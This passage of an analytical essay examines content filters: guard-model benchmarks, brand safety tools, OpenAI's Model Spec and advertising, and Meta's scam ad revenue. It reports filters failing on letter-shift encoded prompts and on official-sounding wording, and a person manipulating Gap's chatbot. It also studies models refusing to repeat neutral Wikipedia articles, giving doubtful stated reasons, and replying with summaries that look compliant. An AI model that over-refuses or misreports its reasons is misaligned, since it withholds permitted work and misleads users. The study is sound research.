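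The results on encoded text support this explanation. Some prompts in TRACE use simple codes, such as replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet. On these prompts, the larger PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 91 to 5, and gpt-oss-safeguard's fell from 87 to 15.

The results for BabelSafe's disguised requests only partly support the idea that filters depend on alarming words. Filters missed most of the unsafe requests, as expected. But the harmless versions also mention dangerous things, and nine of the 11 existing filters flagged no more than 2% of them. A filter that searched only for dangerous words would have flagged far more. Filters also seem to respond to tone, so that calm, official language makes both harmless and harmful requests look safe.

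TRACE includes five families of guard model in more than one size, and in all five the largest version scored higher than the smallest. If larger models are better at using context, they should improve more on answers, which a filter has to judge together with the prompt, than on prompts alone. Only two families did. The 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard scored 4.5 points higher on answers than the 0.6-billion version and almost the same on prompts, and it used roughly 13 times the computing per token. The larger of the two Llama Guard 3 models improved more on prompts.

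A small, well-trained model can also beat a much larger one. On prompts, the smallest YuFeng-XGuard scored 22 points higher than Llama Guard 4, a model 20 times its size. It scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and generates reasoning before it classifies a prompt.

Reasoning appeared to help much more on BabelSafe, where gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72% of the disguised unsafe requests and Qwen3Guard caught 4%. But gpt-oss-safeguard had also been given the rule to enforce, so the test cannot separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of having the rule. The smaller BabelGuard caught 57% without the rule or any written reasoning, which suggests that a company can get much of the benefit by paying once for better training examples. The larger BabelGuard caught nearly all of the disguised unsafe requests but wrongly flagged 19% of the disguised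 safe ones.

In the earlier example, gpt-oss-safeguard costs roughly 8 cents per thousand requests, so the cost of computing is unlikely to stop a company from checking intent. Gathering the necessary information can cost much more. Someone has to write a rule for each country, the filter has to process whole conversations, and judging a reclaimed slur would require the author's identity, which many users would not want a company to record.

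Audits cannot show why a company sells or uses a filter with these faults. The company may have wanted to save money, lacked good training data or never tested for the problem, and each would produce the same errors.

### Free filters and the end of Perspective

A small forum or news site with no budget for any of this can use a free service, or download a guard model and pay only for the computing. Either way, it usually enforces someone else's definition of harm. Perspective covers toxic comments, OpenAI's filter covers categories such as hate and harassment, and ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A forum for suicide survivors, or one where people reclaim slurs, needs different rules. It can write them into the instructions of a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, but it cannot change the categories of OpenAI's free filter.

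What a site removes depends on which moderation service it uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and general-purpose models. Their test sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some added a call for hostility or harm. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *ai platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Mistral's service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hateful. The systems' results matched more often for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about education, personal interests or class.

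Many sites will soon have to make this choice again. Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its users have included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. Discourse, which makes forum software, had an official plugin that used Perspective to warn people before they posted or to flag posts for moderators. Its staff now advise forums to migrate.

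Switching filters can change a site's moderation in ways its owners did not intend. If the forum with 10,000 comments, 200 of them hateful, moved from Perspective to OpenAI's free filter, false alarms would rise from about 320 to almost 1,700 and misses from about 40 to 50, at the 2024 rates for explicit hate. If a moderator spends a minute on each false alarm, the switch would add more than 22 hours of work. At the rates for implied hate, false alarms would instead fall from about 2,100 to 900, and misses would hardly change. OpenAI has replaced its filter since then, so the current rates may differ. The forum would have to test the new filter on its own comments to find out, and it has until the end of December to compare it with Perspective.

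## Advertisers' filters and their errors

Audits of AI filters cannot show why a company puts up with a filter's faults. The purpose of brand safety tools is clearer, because advertisers buy them to keep their brands away from embarrassing material. Smith, Grossman and colleagues, in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, cite a survey of more than 200 decision-makers at companies with large advertising budgets, who would pay nearly 50% more for a guarantee that their advertisements appear only beside safe content. The audience measurement company Nielsen agreed to buy DoubleVerify, which makes these tools, for $2.15 billion, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen To Buy DoubleVerify For $2.15B* (2026).

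### How the tools work

Most advertisers do not choose the pages on which their advertisements appear. When someone opens a news article, the site offers its advertising space in an auction that closes within milliseconds, and software bids on each advertiser's behalf. According to *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026), the auction leaves no time to read the page, so vendors such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) visit pages in advance and assign each one to categories such as violence or drugs, usually with a level of risk. Before bidding, the software looks up the stored rating, and it does not bid if the page breaks the advertiser's rules. A second check can run after the purchase, when the advertisement loads, and either report what surrounds the advertisement or stop it from appearing.

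Keyword lists are cruder. The tool avoids any page that contains a word on the advertiser's list, such as "attack" or "injury". Publishers told the ad-checking company CHEQ that some lists had grown to 3,000 words (*The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers*, 2019).

The check before purchase resembles an input filter, but blocking a page saves the advertiser no money, because the same budget is spent on another page. A false positive therefore costs the advertiser very little, while the publisher loses a sale.

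### The YouTube boycott and GARM

The term "brand safety" became common in 2017, after *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for large brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. More than 250 advertisers suspended their spending, by the paper's count. Rijo writes that a senior Google executive apologised publicly on March 20, and that the company announced stricter content policies and new controls for advertisers the next day.

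Advertisers then tried to agree on what they wanted to avoid. In 2019, members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), including Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Mastercard, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). Its 2020 framework listed 11 categories of material unfit for any advertiser, from adult content to terrorism, and set three levels of risk for less extreme material.

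GARM closed in August 2024, days after Elon Musk's social media company X sued the WFA and several of its members. X, which had rejoined GARM only a month before suing (MediaPost, *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*), accused them of an illegal boycott that had cost it billions of dollars. *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024) reports that GARM could not afford to fight the case. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X had not shown any harm that antitrust law covers (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). X appealed and then settled in July. The WFA promised not to restart GARM or create anything similar.

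### What keyword lists block

CHEQ, a company that sells an alternative to keyword lists, commissioned the best-known estimates of overblocking from the University of Baltimore's business school. CHEQ reports that the lists wrongly blocked 57% of neutral or positive news articles, and 73% of those about LGBTQ people, because of words such as "lesbian" and "same-sex". The lists also blocked an article about the first image of a black hole because it contained the word "violent". CHEQ estimated that overblocking cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019.

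That total is doubtful. According to CHEQ's stated method, American news sites earned $12 billion from advertising, 40% of their content was safe, keyword lists wrongly blocked 57% of that safe content, and the lists applied to 80% of advertisements. Multiplying these figures gives about $2.2 billion, but the published total is close to the result when the 80% is left out. The calculation also assumes that a blocked space earns nothing, although an advertiser with a shorter list might buy it. The figure for LGBTQ news also comes from CHEQ, which has a stake in the results, but it is consistent with the finding by Proebsting and colleagues that AI filters were more likely to block harmless text about identity.

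IAS also sells a machine-learning tool that judges a page's subject and tone, as an alternative to keyword lists. In 2025 it compared the two methods on Reuters' website. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reports that a typical keyword list would have blocked 54% of the news pages that IAS's tool cleared. For lifestyle pages the figure was 4.27%, but the pages it would have blocked accounted for 13.5% of the section's advertising views. One was an article about a film shoot whose web address contained the word "shot". Some advertisers had blocked "Paris" after the Notre-Dame fire in 2019 and never removed it, so their lists later blocked coverage of the 2024 Olympics.

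The test did not involve real advertising campaigns, and it treated the results of IAS's own tool as correct. IAS says keyword lists alone now block 0.25% of the advertising views it handles, but Reuters' digital manager believes most advertisers still use long lists. Both could be right, because news is a small part of the web and the 0.25% appears to leave out views that another rule would also have blocked.

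### Three vendors, one article

Vendors hoped that AI would make fewer such mistakes than keyword lists. Smith and colleagues examined ratings from the vendors IAS, DoubleVerify and Oracle, which closed its advertising business in 2024. Some publishers load these ratings into their own pages, where outsiders can read them. The researchers collected data from 4,352 articles on 51 news sites and found ratings for 3,219. Of these, 44% had an unsafe rating from at least one vendor.

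| Vendor | Categories | Articles rated | Unsafe, all articles | Unsafe, general news sites | Unsafe, specialist sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAS | 29 | 1,666 | 54% | 62% | 44% |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 1,261 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Oracle | 10 | 1,053 | 22% | 33% | 16% |

The vendors rated different sites, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But a tool with more categories has more chances to flag a harmless page by mistake. If each category wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, independently of the others, ten categories would flag about 10% of them and 29 would flag about 25%.

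Many of the articles in the 44% really are about wars or crimes, and the researchers had no set of correct answers to compare the ratings with, so the figure is not an error rate. The researchers also used a strict definition, generally counting an article as unsafe if IAS saw even a low risk in any category. By that definition, 32 of 42 Reuters articles were unsafe, whereas IAS treated low-risk and medium-risk pages as suitable in its own test on Reuters. An advertiser that avoids only terrorism would still buy space beside many of the articles in the 44%.

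Disagreement between vendors is better evidence of error. Vendors disagreed on 23% of the 583 articles that exactly two of them had rated. They disagreed on 42% of the articles that all three had rated, but there were only 89 of these, all from Forbes. If each article has one correct rating, at least one vendor was wrong on each of the 37 disputed Forbes articles, so at least 37 of the 267 individual ratings (14%) were wrong.

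Some agreement happens by chance, so Smith and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D / E

Here D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.35 for the three vendors together and between 0.19 and 0.53 for each pair.

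IAS was the strictest vendor overall, yet it passed 21 articles that Oracle rated unsafe, so the vendors differed in more than strictness. They disagreed more on individual subjects. In 27 of the 31 cases where IAS or Oracle flagged an article for hate speech, the other disagreed.

Some ratings were plainly wrong. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung phones as high risk for drugs, and one about plans for an Arizona highway as medium risk for adult content. Oracle flagged a *New Yorker* article about Black identity as crime-related. DoubleVerify did not flag an article about exploding pagers in Lebanon for death or injury, although the article reported nine dead and 2,750 injured.

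Smith and colleagues suggest that the lack of a common standard since GARM's end may contribute to the disagreement, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The pagers exploded in September 2024, about five weeks after GARM closed, so the vendors had probably built much of their rating systems while its framework was still in use.

### The words Google blocked

Google's own advertising tools had similar problems. One lets advertisers search for YouTube videos to advertise on. In November 2020, the news organisation The Markup tested it with 62 terms related to social and racial justice, taken from advocacy groups' lists. According to The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements*, Google fully blocked 17 of the terms and partly blocked three. It blocked "Black power" but not "White power", and "Muslim fashion" but not "Christian fashion". In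 a companion investigation, The Markup found that more than three years after the boycott, advertisers could still search with more than two-thirds of a list of hate phrases.

After The Markup contacted Google, the company blocked some of the hate phrases and another 32 of the social justice terms, bringing the blocked share of the social justice list to 84%. It also made the new blocks look like searches with no results, so outsiders could no longer tell them apart. Google did not explain why. Its response removed the embarrassing contrast between the two lists but made it harder for advertisers to support videos about racial justice. The blocks did not remove any videos, and ads placed in other ways could still run on them.

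### What the tools missed

In late 2024, the advertising research company Adalytics came across the image-hosting site imgbb.com and its sister site ibb.co while studying ads that websites had shown to bots instead of people. Anyone could upload a picture there without an account, hide it from search engines and set it to delete itself. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which handles US reports of child abuse material, had notified the site of 27 such items between 2021 and 2023.

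Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* (2025) reports that the site carried advertisements for Mastercard, Starbucks, Unilever and many other large companies, as well as the US Department of Homeland Security and the charity Save the Children. Adalytics found one archived page with advertisements beside what looked like a sexual image of a young child, and reported it to the authorities. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined images that Adalytics had reported and believed they met Canada's legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

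Several advertisers told Adalytics that their brand safety vendors had marked every ad they measured on the site as safe or suitable. The advertisers often could not check this because their buying software showed only which site had carried an ad, not which page.

DoubleVerify responded the same day with its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025). The company wrote that the site accounted for 0.000047% of the ads it had measured in the previous 30 days, or about one in two million, and that it had blocked tens of thousands of other ads there. It said it had rated some of the site's pages as adult content but left pages with little ad traffic unrated. Customers could choose to avoid unrated pages, and most users of its main pre-purchase tool did, according to the company. DoubleVerify also objected that finding its code on a page does not prove that a block failed, because some customers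 pay only for measurement.

The last point is fair, and Adalytics makes it too. Its evidence has other limits. Adalytics relied mainly on an archive of pages that a bot had visited, so it could not measure how often people saw the advertisements. Deliberately viewing child abuse material is a crime, so Adalytics stopped looking when it recognised the image and published only examples with adult pornography. It makes no claim about the scale of the problem, and acknowledges that vendors may have warned customers who chose to keep advertising there.

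DoubleVerify's percentage doesn't show how often its tools miss the crime, because any rare crime will make up a tiny share of what a large company measures. The company also said it had rated some pages as adult content, which seems to conflict with the advertisers' reports of perfect scores, although their advertisements may have run on other pages or been checked by another vendor.

An earlier report, Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology*, made a similar finding. Some brands whose ads ran on hateful pages confirmed that they were paying for checks before and after purchase and for keyword blocking.

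### Why both errors happen at once

Many of these tools judge a page mainly by its words. They may block a news report about a child abuser's trial because it contains many words that advertisers avoid, and miss an abusive picture on a page with no words. The Media Rating Council, which audits advertising measurement, drew attention to this gap in *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025). It gave vendors six months to stop using the name "brand safety" for tools that check only text. To use that name, a vendor must pass an audit that covers images, video and audio. Few had volunteered for one. In 2026, Zefr became the first outside vendor to pass, according to Digiday's *Brand safety is moving from fear to curiosity*. DoubleVerify advertises software that analyses images, but Adalytics could not tell whether it was in use on the image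 site.

Vendors also save money by rating the busiest pages first. DoubleVerify rates a page only after it has carried enough advertisements, because rating every page on the web would not be feasible. This works well for popular news articles but badly for illegal images, whose owners want few people to find them. Some vendors also give an unrated page the rating of the whole site, a practice Ivie and colleagues want them to disclose. That could explain how an unchecked page came to count as safe, though Adalytics' evidence does not show that it happened here.

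An advertiser also loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a harmless page, so it has good reason to pay for a tool that avoids any subject that might look bad, such as war reporting. If the filter misses a hidden page, the advertiser loses nothing until someone like Adalytics publishes it, although the child in the picture is harmed either way. The advertiser therefore has little reason to pay for a search of obscure image pages.

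DoubleVerify wrote that "we are not a CSAM [child sexual abuse material] detection company". But a basic check would have cost little, because NCMEC publishes a yearly list of the services it has notified, and imgbb was on it. In a letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2025), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked DoubleVerify whether it reviewed those lists. A notice doesn't prove that a site tolerates abuse, since NCMEC also notifies responsible services and foreign hotlines, but several notices in three years were a reason to look more closely. DoubleVerify evidently had the means to act, since it moved to block the site for its customers on the day of the report and promised a new category for file-sharing sites that criminals could abuse.

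### What pressure from advertisers achieved

Advertisers can get a platform to change its policies quickly, as Google did within days of the 2017 boycott. Brand safety tools can also cut off money from harmful sites without removing any content, as with DoubleVerify's blocks on the image site. In Adalytics' sample, several advertising companies never placed an advertisement there, and Google appeared to have stopped by January 2025. If enough advertisers avoid a site, it has less money to stay online.

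Evidence that this pressure reduced extremist material is much weaker. The record of the 2017 boycott is mostly apologies, new rules and new controls, not counts of extremist videos before and after. Google responded in part by removing advertisements from more kinds of offensive content, which protects advertisers but can leave the videos online. The Markup's test of hate phrases suggests that even the advertising controls were incomplete more than three years later.

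The pressure may also fade once the scandal passes. In June 2025, the Media Rating Council accredited Facebook's and Instagram's feeds for brand safety. Meta withdrew from the audits less than four months later, according to Daily Research News Online's *Meta Opts Out of MRC Brand Safety Audit* (2025). Snap and the advertising company GumGum had recently withdrawn too. Advertisers left X after Musk's takeover, reportedly because of its lax moderation of hate speech, and X sued them, according to Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*.

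Studies disagree on whether appearing alongside controversial or offensive content damages a brand. Smith and colleagues cite one in which advertisements shown before controversial YouTube videos worked as well as usual, and others in which appearing near offensive content hurt the advertiser. If the direct damage is small, advertisers will act mainly when journalists are watching where their ads appear.

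Acting together has also become legally risky in the United States. In April 2026 the competition regulator, the FTC, accused the advertising groups WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018 to impose common brand safety standards. It argued that this had reduced competition between them and cut off funding for disfavoured political views. The three settled, and a court approved orders that bar them from agreeing on common standards. A later order against Havas means that FTC restrictions now cover all six of the largest agency groups.

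These orders make it harder to fix the disagreement that Smith and colleagues found. The researchers call for shared definitions of each category, a public set of test articles and a way for publishers to appeal, and expect advertisers and publishers to demand these changes together. A single advertiser can still set its own rules, but it has far less influence over a platform than 250 advertisers together.

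The same tools are now reaching AI chatbots. In October 2026, IAS announced that it had begun rating advertisements inside ChatGPT for a small group of advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, notes that IAS did not disclose its method and that OpenAI has said it keeps conversations private from advertisers. A private conversation is harder to rate than a news article because IAS cannot read it in advance. If IAS applies its news categories, it will rate conversations about drugs or a death in the family as risky places to advertise. Many users would be glad to see no advertisements in these conversations, but OpenAI would earn less from the conversations in which people most need careful answers.

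## Changes in AI companies' content rules

OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT, so it has the same reason as YouTube to care about what appears beside a brand's name. This could lead to *policy drift*, a gradual change in content rules from protecting people at risk to protecting the company's reputation. One sign would be a company rewriting its rules to give its reputation more weight. Another would be its models refusing more requests that are merely embarrassing while stopping no more of the dangerous ones. It would also be a sign if vendors began selling protection from embarrassment and protection from harm as one product after keeping the two separate.

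### OpenAI's written rules

Since 2024, OpenAI has published the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, so outsiders can compare versions. The document has covered reputation from the start, as the first version included the aim that the model should reflect well on OpenAI. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* suggested that OpenAI should say so if it meant this aim to block otherwise helpful answers.

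Later versions of the Model Spec describe the aim differently. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 revision, lists preventing serious harm alongside "maintaining OpenAI's license to operate". The October version (OpenAI, 2025) explains that phrase as protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm". There is no sign that reputation gained weight with the new wording. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that the part of the Model Spec that sets out these goals is not a direct instruction to the model.

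The February 2025 revision also loosened the rules on politics and culture. OpenAI wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does not cause significant harm. A company that cared only about avoiding embarrassment would probably have kept its models away from such subjects, but looser rules can also be good for business. The October 2025 version gives developers broad latitude, in the expectation that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, point to a Trump administration policy from July 2025 that limits federal contracts to "ideologically neutral" models. The policy came too late to explain the February revision, but it gives a company that wants those contracts a reason to keep the looser rules.

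On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Reputation is not among the five values, but OpenAI may still be pursuing it, since the values describe how the model should behave and reputation was a goal for the company.

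OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the cuts included whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he does not consider matters of style. A move away from brand protection could explain the cuts to tone guidance, because a consistent tone is part of a brand, but it may not explain the loss of those sections. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them similar overall. The "red line" principles, which forbid help with weapons of mass destruction and child abuse, among other things, had not changed.

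Mowshowitz dislikes one change that looks a little like drift. OpenAI's description of the rules that no user or developer can override now emphasizes preventing physical harm less, and protecting private information and obeying the law more. Lawbreaking can lead to legal action against OpenAI. However, the 2025 version already listed lawbreaking next to physical harm, and a privacy rule protects the people whose information a model might reveal.

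### What the models refuse

A company's AI models may not follow its written rules. Dai and colleagues built a system to track refusals over time. They chose 421 topics, 401 from the research subjects of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from a study of censorship on the Chinese web. They matched these topics with 3,121 Wikipedia articles. About every two weeks from July to September 2025, they asked AI models to repeat each article word for word. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its successor GPT-5 (from its release in August) and the chat model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's free moderation filter. They expected few refusals because Wikipedia is neutral in tone and already public.

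| System | Articles refused | Refused on sensitive Chinese topics | Subject refused most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |
| OpenAI's filter | 2.4% | 5.2% | Sensitive Chinese topics |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Sensitive Chinese topics |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Sensitive Chinese topics |

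The fall in refusal rates from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 may have little to do with content rules, although Dai and colleagues treat it as confirmation of OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less often. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the article's length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's, and without those refusals both models refused a little over 1% of the articles. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, describing it as too long and "sensitive", but repeated longer articles more than 380 times. The refusal rates also leave out replies that appear to comply but summarize the article or stop partway, and newer models give such replies more often.

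Two other changes came without an announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the rates for GPT-5 and the filter did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. On September 3, Texas legislators had passed a bill that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication.

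These percentages rest on very few articles. GPT-5's rise came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The researchers kept at most ten articles per topic, so the rise for Israel involved no more than four. With hundreds of topics, a few will rise sharply by chance. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent model, refusing 173 articles on some dates and repeating them on others.

To check whether chance explained an apparent rise in abortion refusals, Dai and colleagues repeated some of the abortion prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 openly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article before. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article used for comparison. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but the team ran these repeated tests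 only afterward, so they do not measure its size. Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion refusals probably did increase, but they do not identify the cause. One of GPT-5's refusals cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages". Such a refusal could protect readers from dangerous self-treatment, OpenAI from a lawsuit, or both.

GPT-5 also cited legal risk far more often than its predecessor. It refused to repeat an article on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against prominent men, on the grounds that the allegations "could be defamatory". This is the study's best evidence of a shift towards protecting the company, since a refusal does little to protect men whose names are already on Wikipedia. But the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the actual cause.

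The study cannot establish drift, because it used almost no text that a filter ought to block. Its results would look the same if GPT-5 had become worse, or much better, at refusing dangerous requests. Cost also limits this kind of monitoring. One round of prompts cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so repeating every prompt 100 times would cost about $5,500 for GPT-4.1 and $15,000 to $21,000 for GPT-5.

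A University of Chicago team led by the doctoral student Lan Gao read the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Users generally reported that the tools blocked obviously malicious material, such as explicit images and scams. Fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists about blocks on ambiguous words. The tools could also block one user's request but allow the same request from another. Most policies listed prohibited content, but few explained how to appeal.

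People who post about moderation are more likely than other users to have had a bad experience, so their posts don't show how often filters wrongly block requests. The posts are even less informative about prohibited requests that filters miss, because someone who gets forbidden help has little reason to complain.

### One filter for harm and embarrassment

Companies that build chatbots for their own customers often buy both kinds of protection together. Google Cloud recommends its cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model as a filter for "content safety, brand safety, and agent misalignment" (an AI agent acting against its operator's wishes). One check for all three costs less than separate checks, but Google's sample instruction, described earlier, has the model label everything it blocks "unsafe".

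A filter can save money and still use more than one label. Another sample instruction on the same page, for moderating content on a platform, asks the model to name the type of harm, such as hate or harassment. Adding that line to the filter's instruction would let a company count dangerous requests separately at almost no cost. Because the filter has to give its reasoning, a company could also get this count from its records, but someone would have to sort those records.

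The clothing company Gap used a chatbot from the startup Sierra on its website. The Information reported that Sierra apologised to Gap after a "bad actor" got the bot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. In EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, says the same person had tried to manipulate the bots of more than a dozen clients. She says Sierra's systems stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, whose guardrails were "inadvertently misconfigured".

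A question about sex toys is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the incident embarrassed Gap, and Sierra apologised to the company. Gap was paying for a chatbot that stayed on topic, just as Chipotle wanted one that took orders and didn't write code. A filter that keeps a chatbot on topic can also prevent harm. The Information's reporters found that the chatbot of AutoRabit, a software company, answered a question about magic mushrooms by recommending a smaller dose for first-time users. A working topic filter would have blocked that question as well as the ones about sex toys.

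The Gap case also suggests that a good filter can fail because of its settings. If Sierra's account is right, buying a more accurate filter would not have helped Gap, but testing the bot before launch might have.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By August 11, it had extended the test to five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). At launch, it kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

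OpenAI's current *Ad policies* (2026) excludes advertisements from two groups of conversations. "Brand-unsafe contexts" include hate, graphic violence, weapons, profanity, political campaigning, wars and disputes over identity. "Sensitive user contexts" include personal illness, grief, loneliness, serious money trouble and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Excluding the second group protects vulnerable people from sales pitches, which goes beyond what an advertiser needs. OpenAI lists a suicide crisis under brand-unsafe contexts, although the person in danger is the user. The label doesn't affect where advertisements appear, but it is another example of one list serving both aims.

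OpenAI's systems check how central a subject is to the conversation and whether the user has disclosed a personal situation, so a passing mention does not necessarily rule out an advertisement. This should avoid some of the mistakes keyword lists make on news sites. However, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes "Negative Phrases", which some advertisers can use for their own placement requirements and which seem to be a keyword list.

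In April 2026, OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes a test by SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking. In July, SE Ranking sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts. Advertisements appeared on about 26% of them, and on 29% of those about healthcare. The prompts were shopping questions, not accounts of someone's illness, so the result does not show that OpenAI broke its rule on personal health. It does suggest that OpenAI no longer blocks advertisements just because a conversation is about health.

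OpenAI says these rules affect only where advertisements appear. Its *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisements run on separate systems, that advertisers cannot change answers, and that the model cannot see an advertisement unless the user shares it. Someone who writes about a death in the family should therefore get the same answer as before, with no advertisement below it. Users of the free plan can turn off advertisements in return for fewer daily messages, so outsiders could check this by comparing many answers to the same questions with advertisements on and off.

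Such a comparison would not detect a slower effect in which advertising income changes the rules for everyone. OpenAI advises advertisers who pay by the click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. In Levenson's example, a 500-token answer costs about 0.75 cents, so one $3 click would pay for 400 answers. A free user's question about running shoes can now earn OpenAI money, while a long conversation about grief only costs it money. The company therefore has a financial reason to exclude fewer conversations from advertising and to keep the excluded ones short. The April change is consistent with the first incentive, although OpenAI describes it as a "more precise approach". There is no evidence so far that OpenAI has shortened sensitive conversations, and it has promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

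### How far the evidence goes

The case for drift at OpenAI is weak, because protecting the company's reputation was already an aim of its first published rules and the rules against the worst harms have stayed in place. The refusals over abortion and legal risk deserve more investigation, but they involve few articles and have other possible explanations. The clearest change in OpenAI's written rules during 2026 was to allow advertisements near medical and financial advice, which gave the company more advertising space to sell but removed some brand protection.

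When asked to repeat an article about Taiwan, DeepSeek's model instead produced text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's refusals probably protect its standing with the government more than its brand. They were common throughout the study, so they are not evidence of drift. Dai and colleagues did not track Anthropic, Google or Meta, whose models might have changed in ways that nobody recorded.

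Keeping the bot on topic and away from embarrassing subjects was part of what businesses like Gap paid for, so "drift" is probably the wrong word in their case. Their users also depend on the filter for protection from harm, but a business that counts only "unsafe" requests can't tell if that protection gets worse.

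## Company documents on the price of enforcement

A company's internal documents sometimes reveal whether it wanted to protect its users or itself, which a refusal doesn't. Employees use these documents to argue over what a safeguard would cost and whether to pay for it. Two leaks from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, contain such arguments, one about scam advertisements and the other about hate speech.

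### Income from banned advertisements

Reuters published three investigations of Meta's advertising business in November and December 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes have since honoured and reprinted them. Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote the documents behind the investigations between 2021 and 2025, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

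Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. A narrower estimate covered only scam ads with clear signs of fraud. Users saw these ads about 15 billion times a day, and Meta earned roughly $7 billion a year from them, or about an eighth of a cent per view.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He did not give a corrected figure. He said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud and other abuse, and had gone ahead with that spending. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.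 He also said Meta fights scams because its users, legitimate advertisers and the company itself don't want them.

The Media Leader reports a lower estimate from Meta that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of the company's 2024 revenue, which would still be $5 billion to $7 billion.

The fall in user reports is encouraging but ambiguous, since people also stop reporting when their reports lead to nothing. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. A Canadian air force recruiter told Reuters that after a scammer hijacked her account, she and her friends reported it more than 100 times. By the time Meta took the account offline, at least five of her current and former military colleagues had lost money. These cases involved messages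 and accounts, not advertisements, so they don't contradict Stone's figure. But Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes how common scams are, so outsiders can't check that figure.

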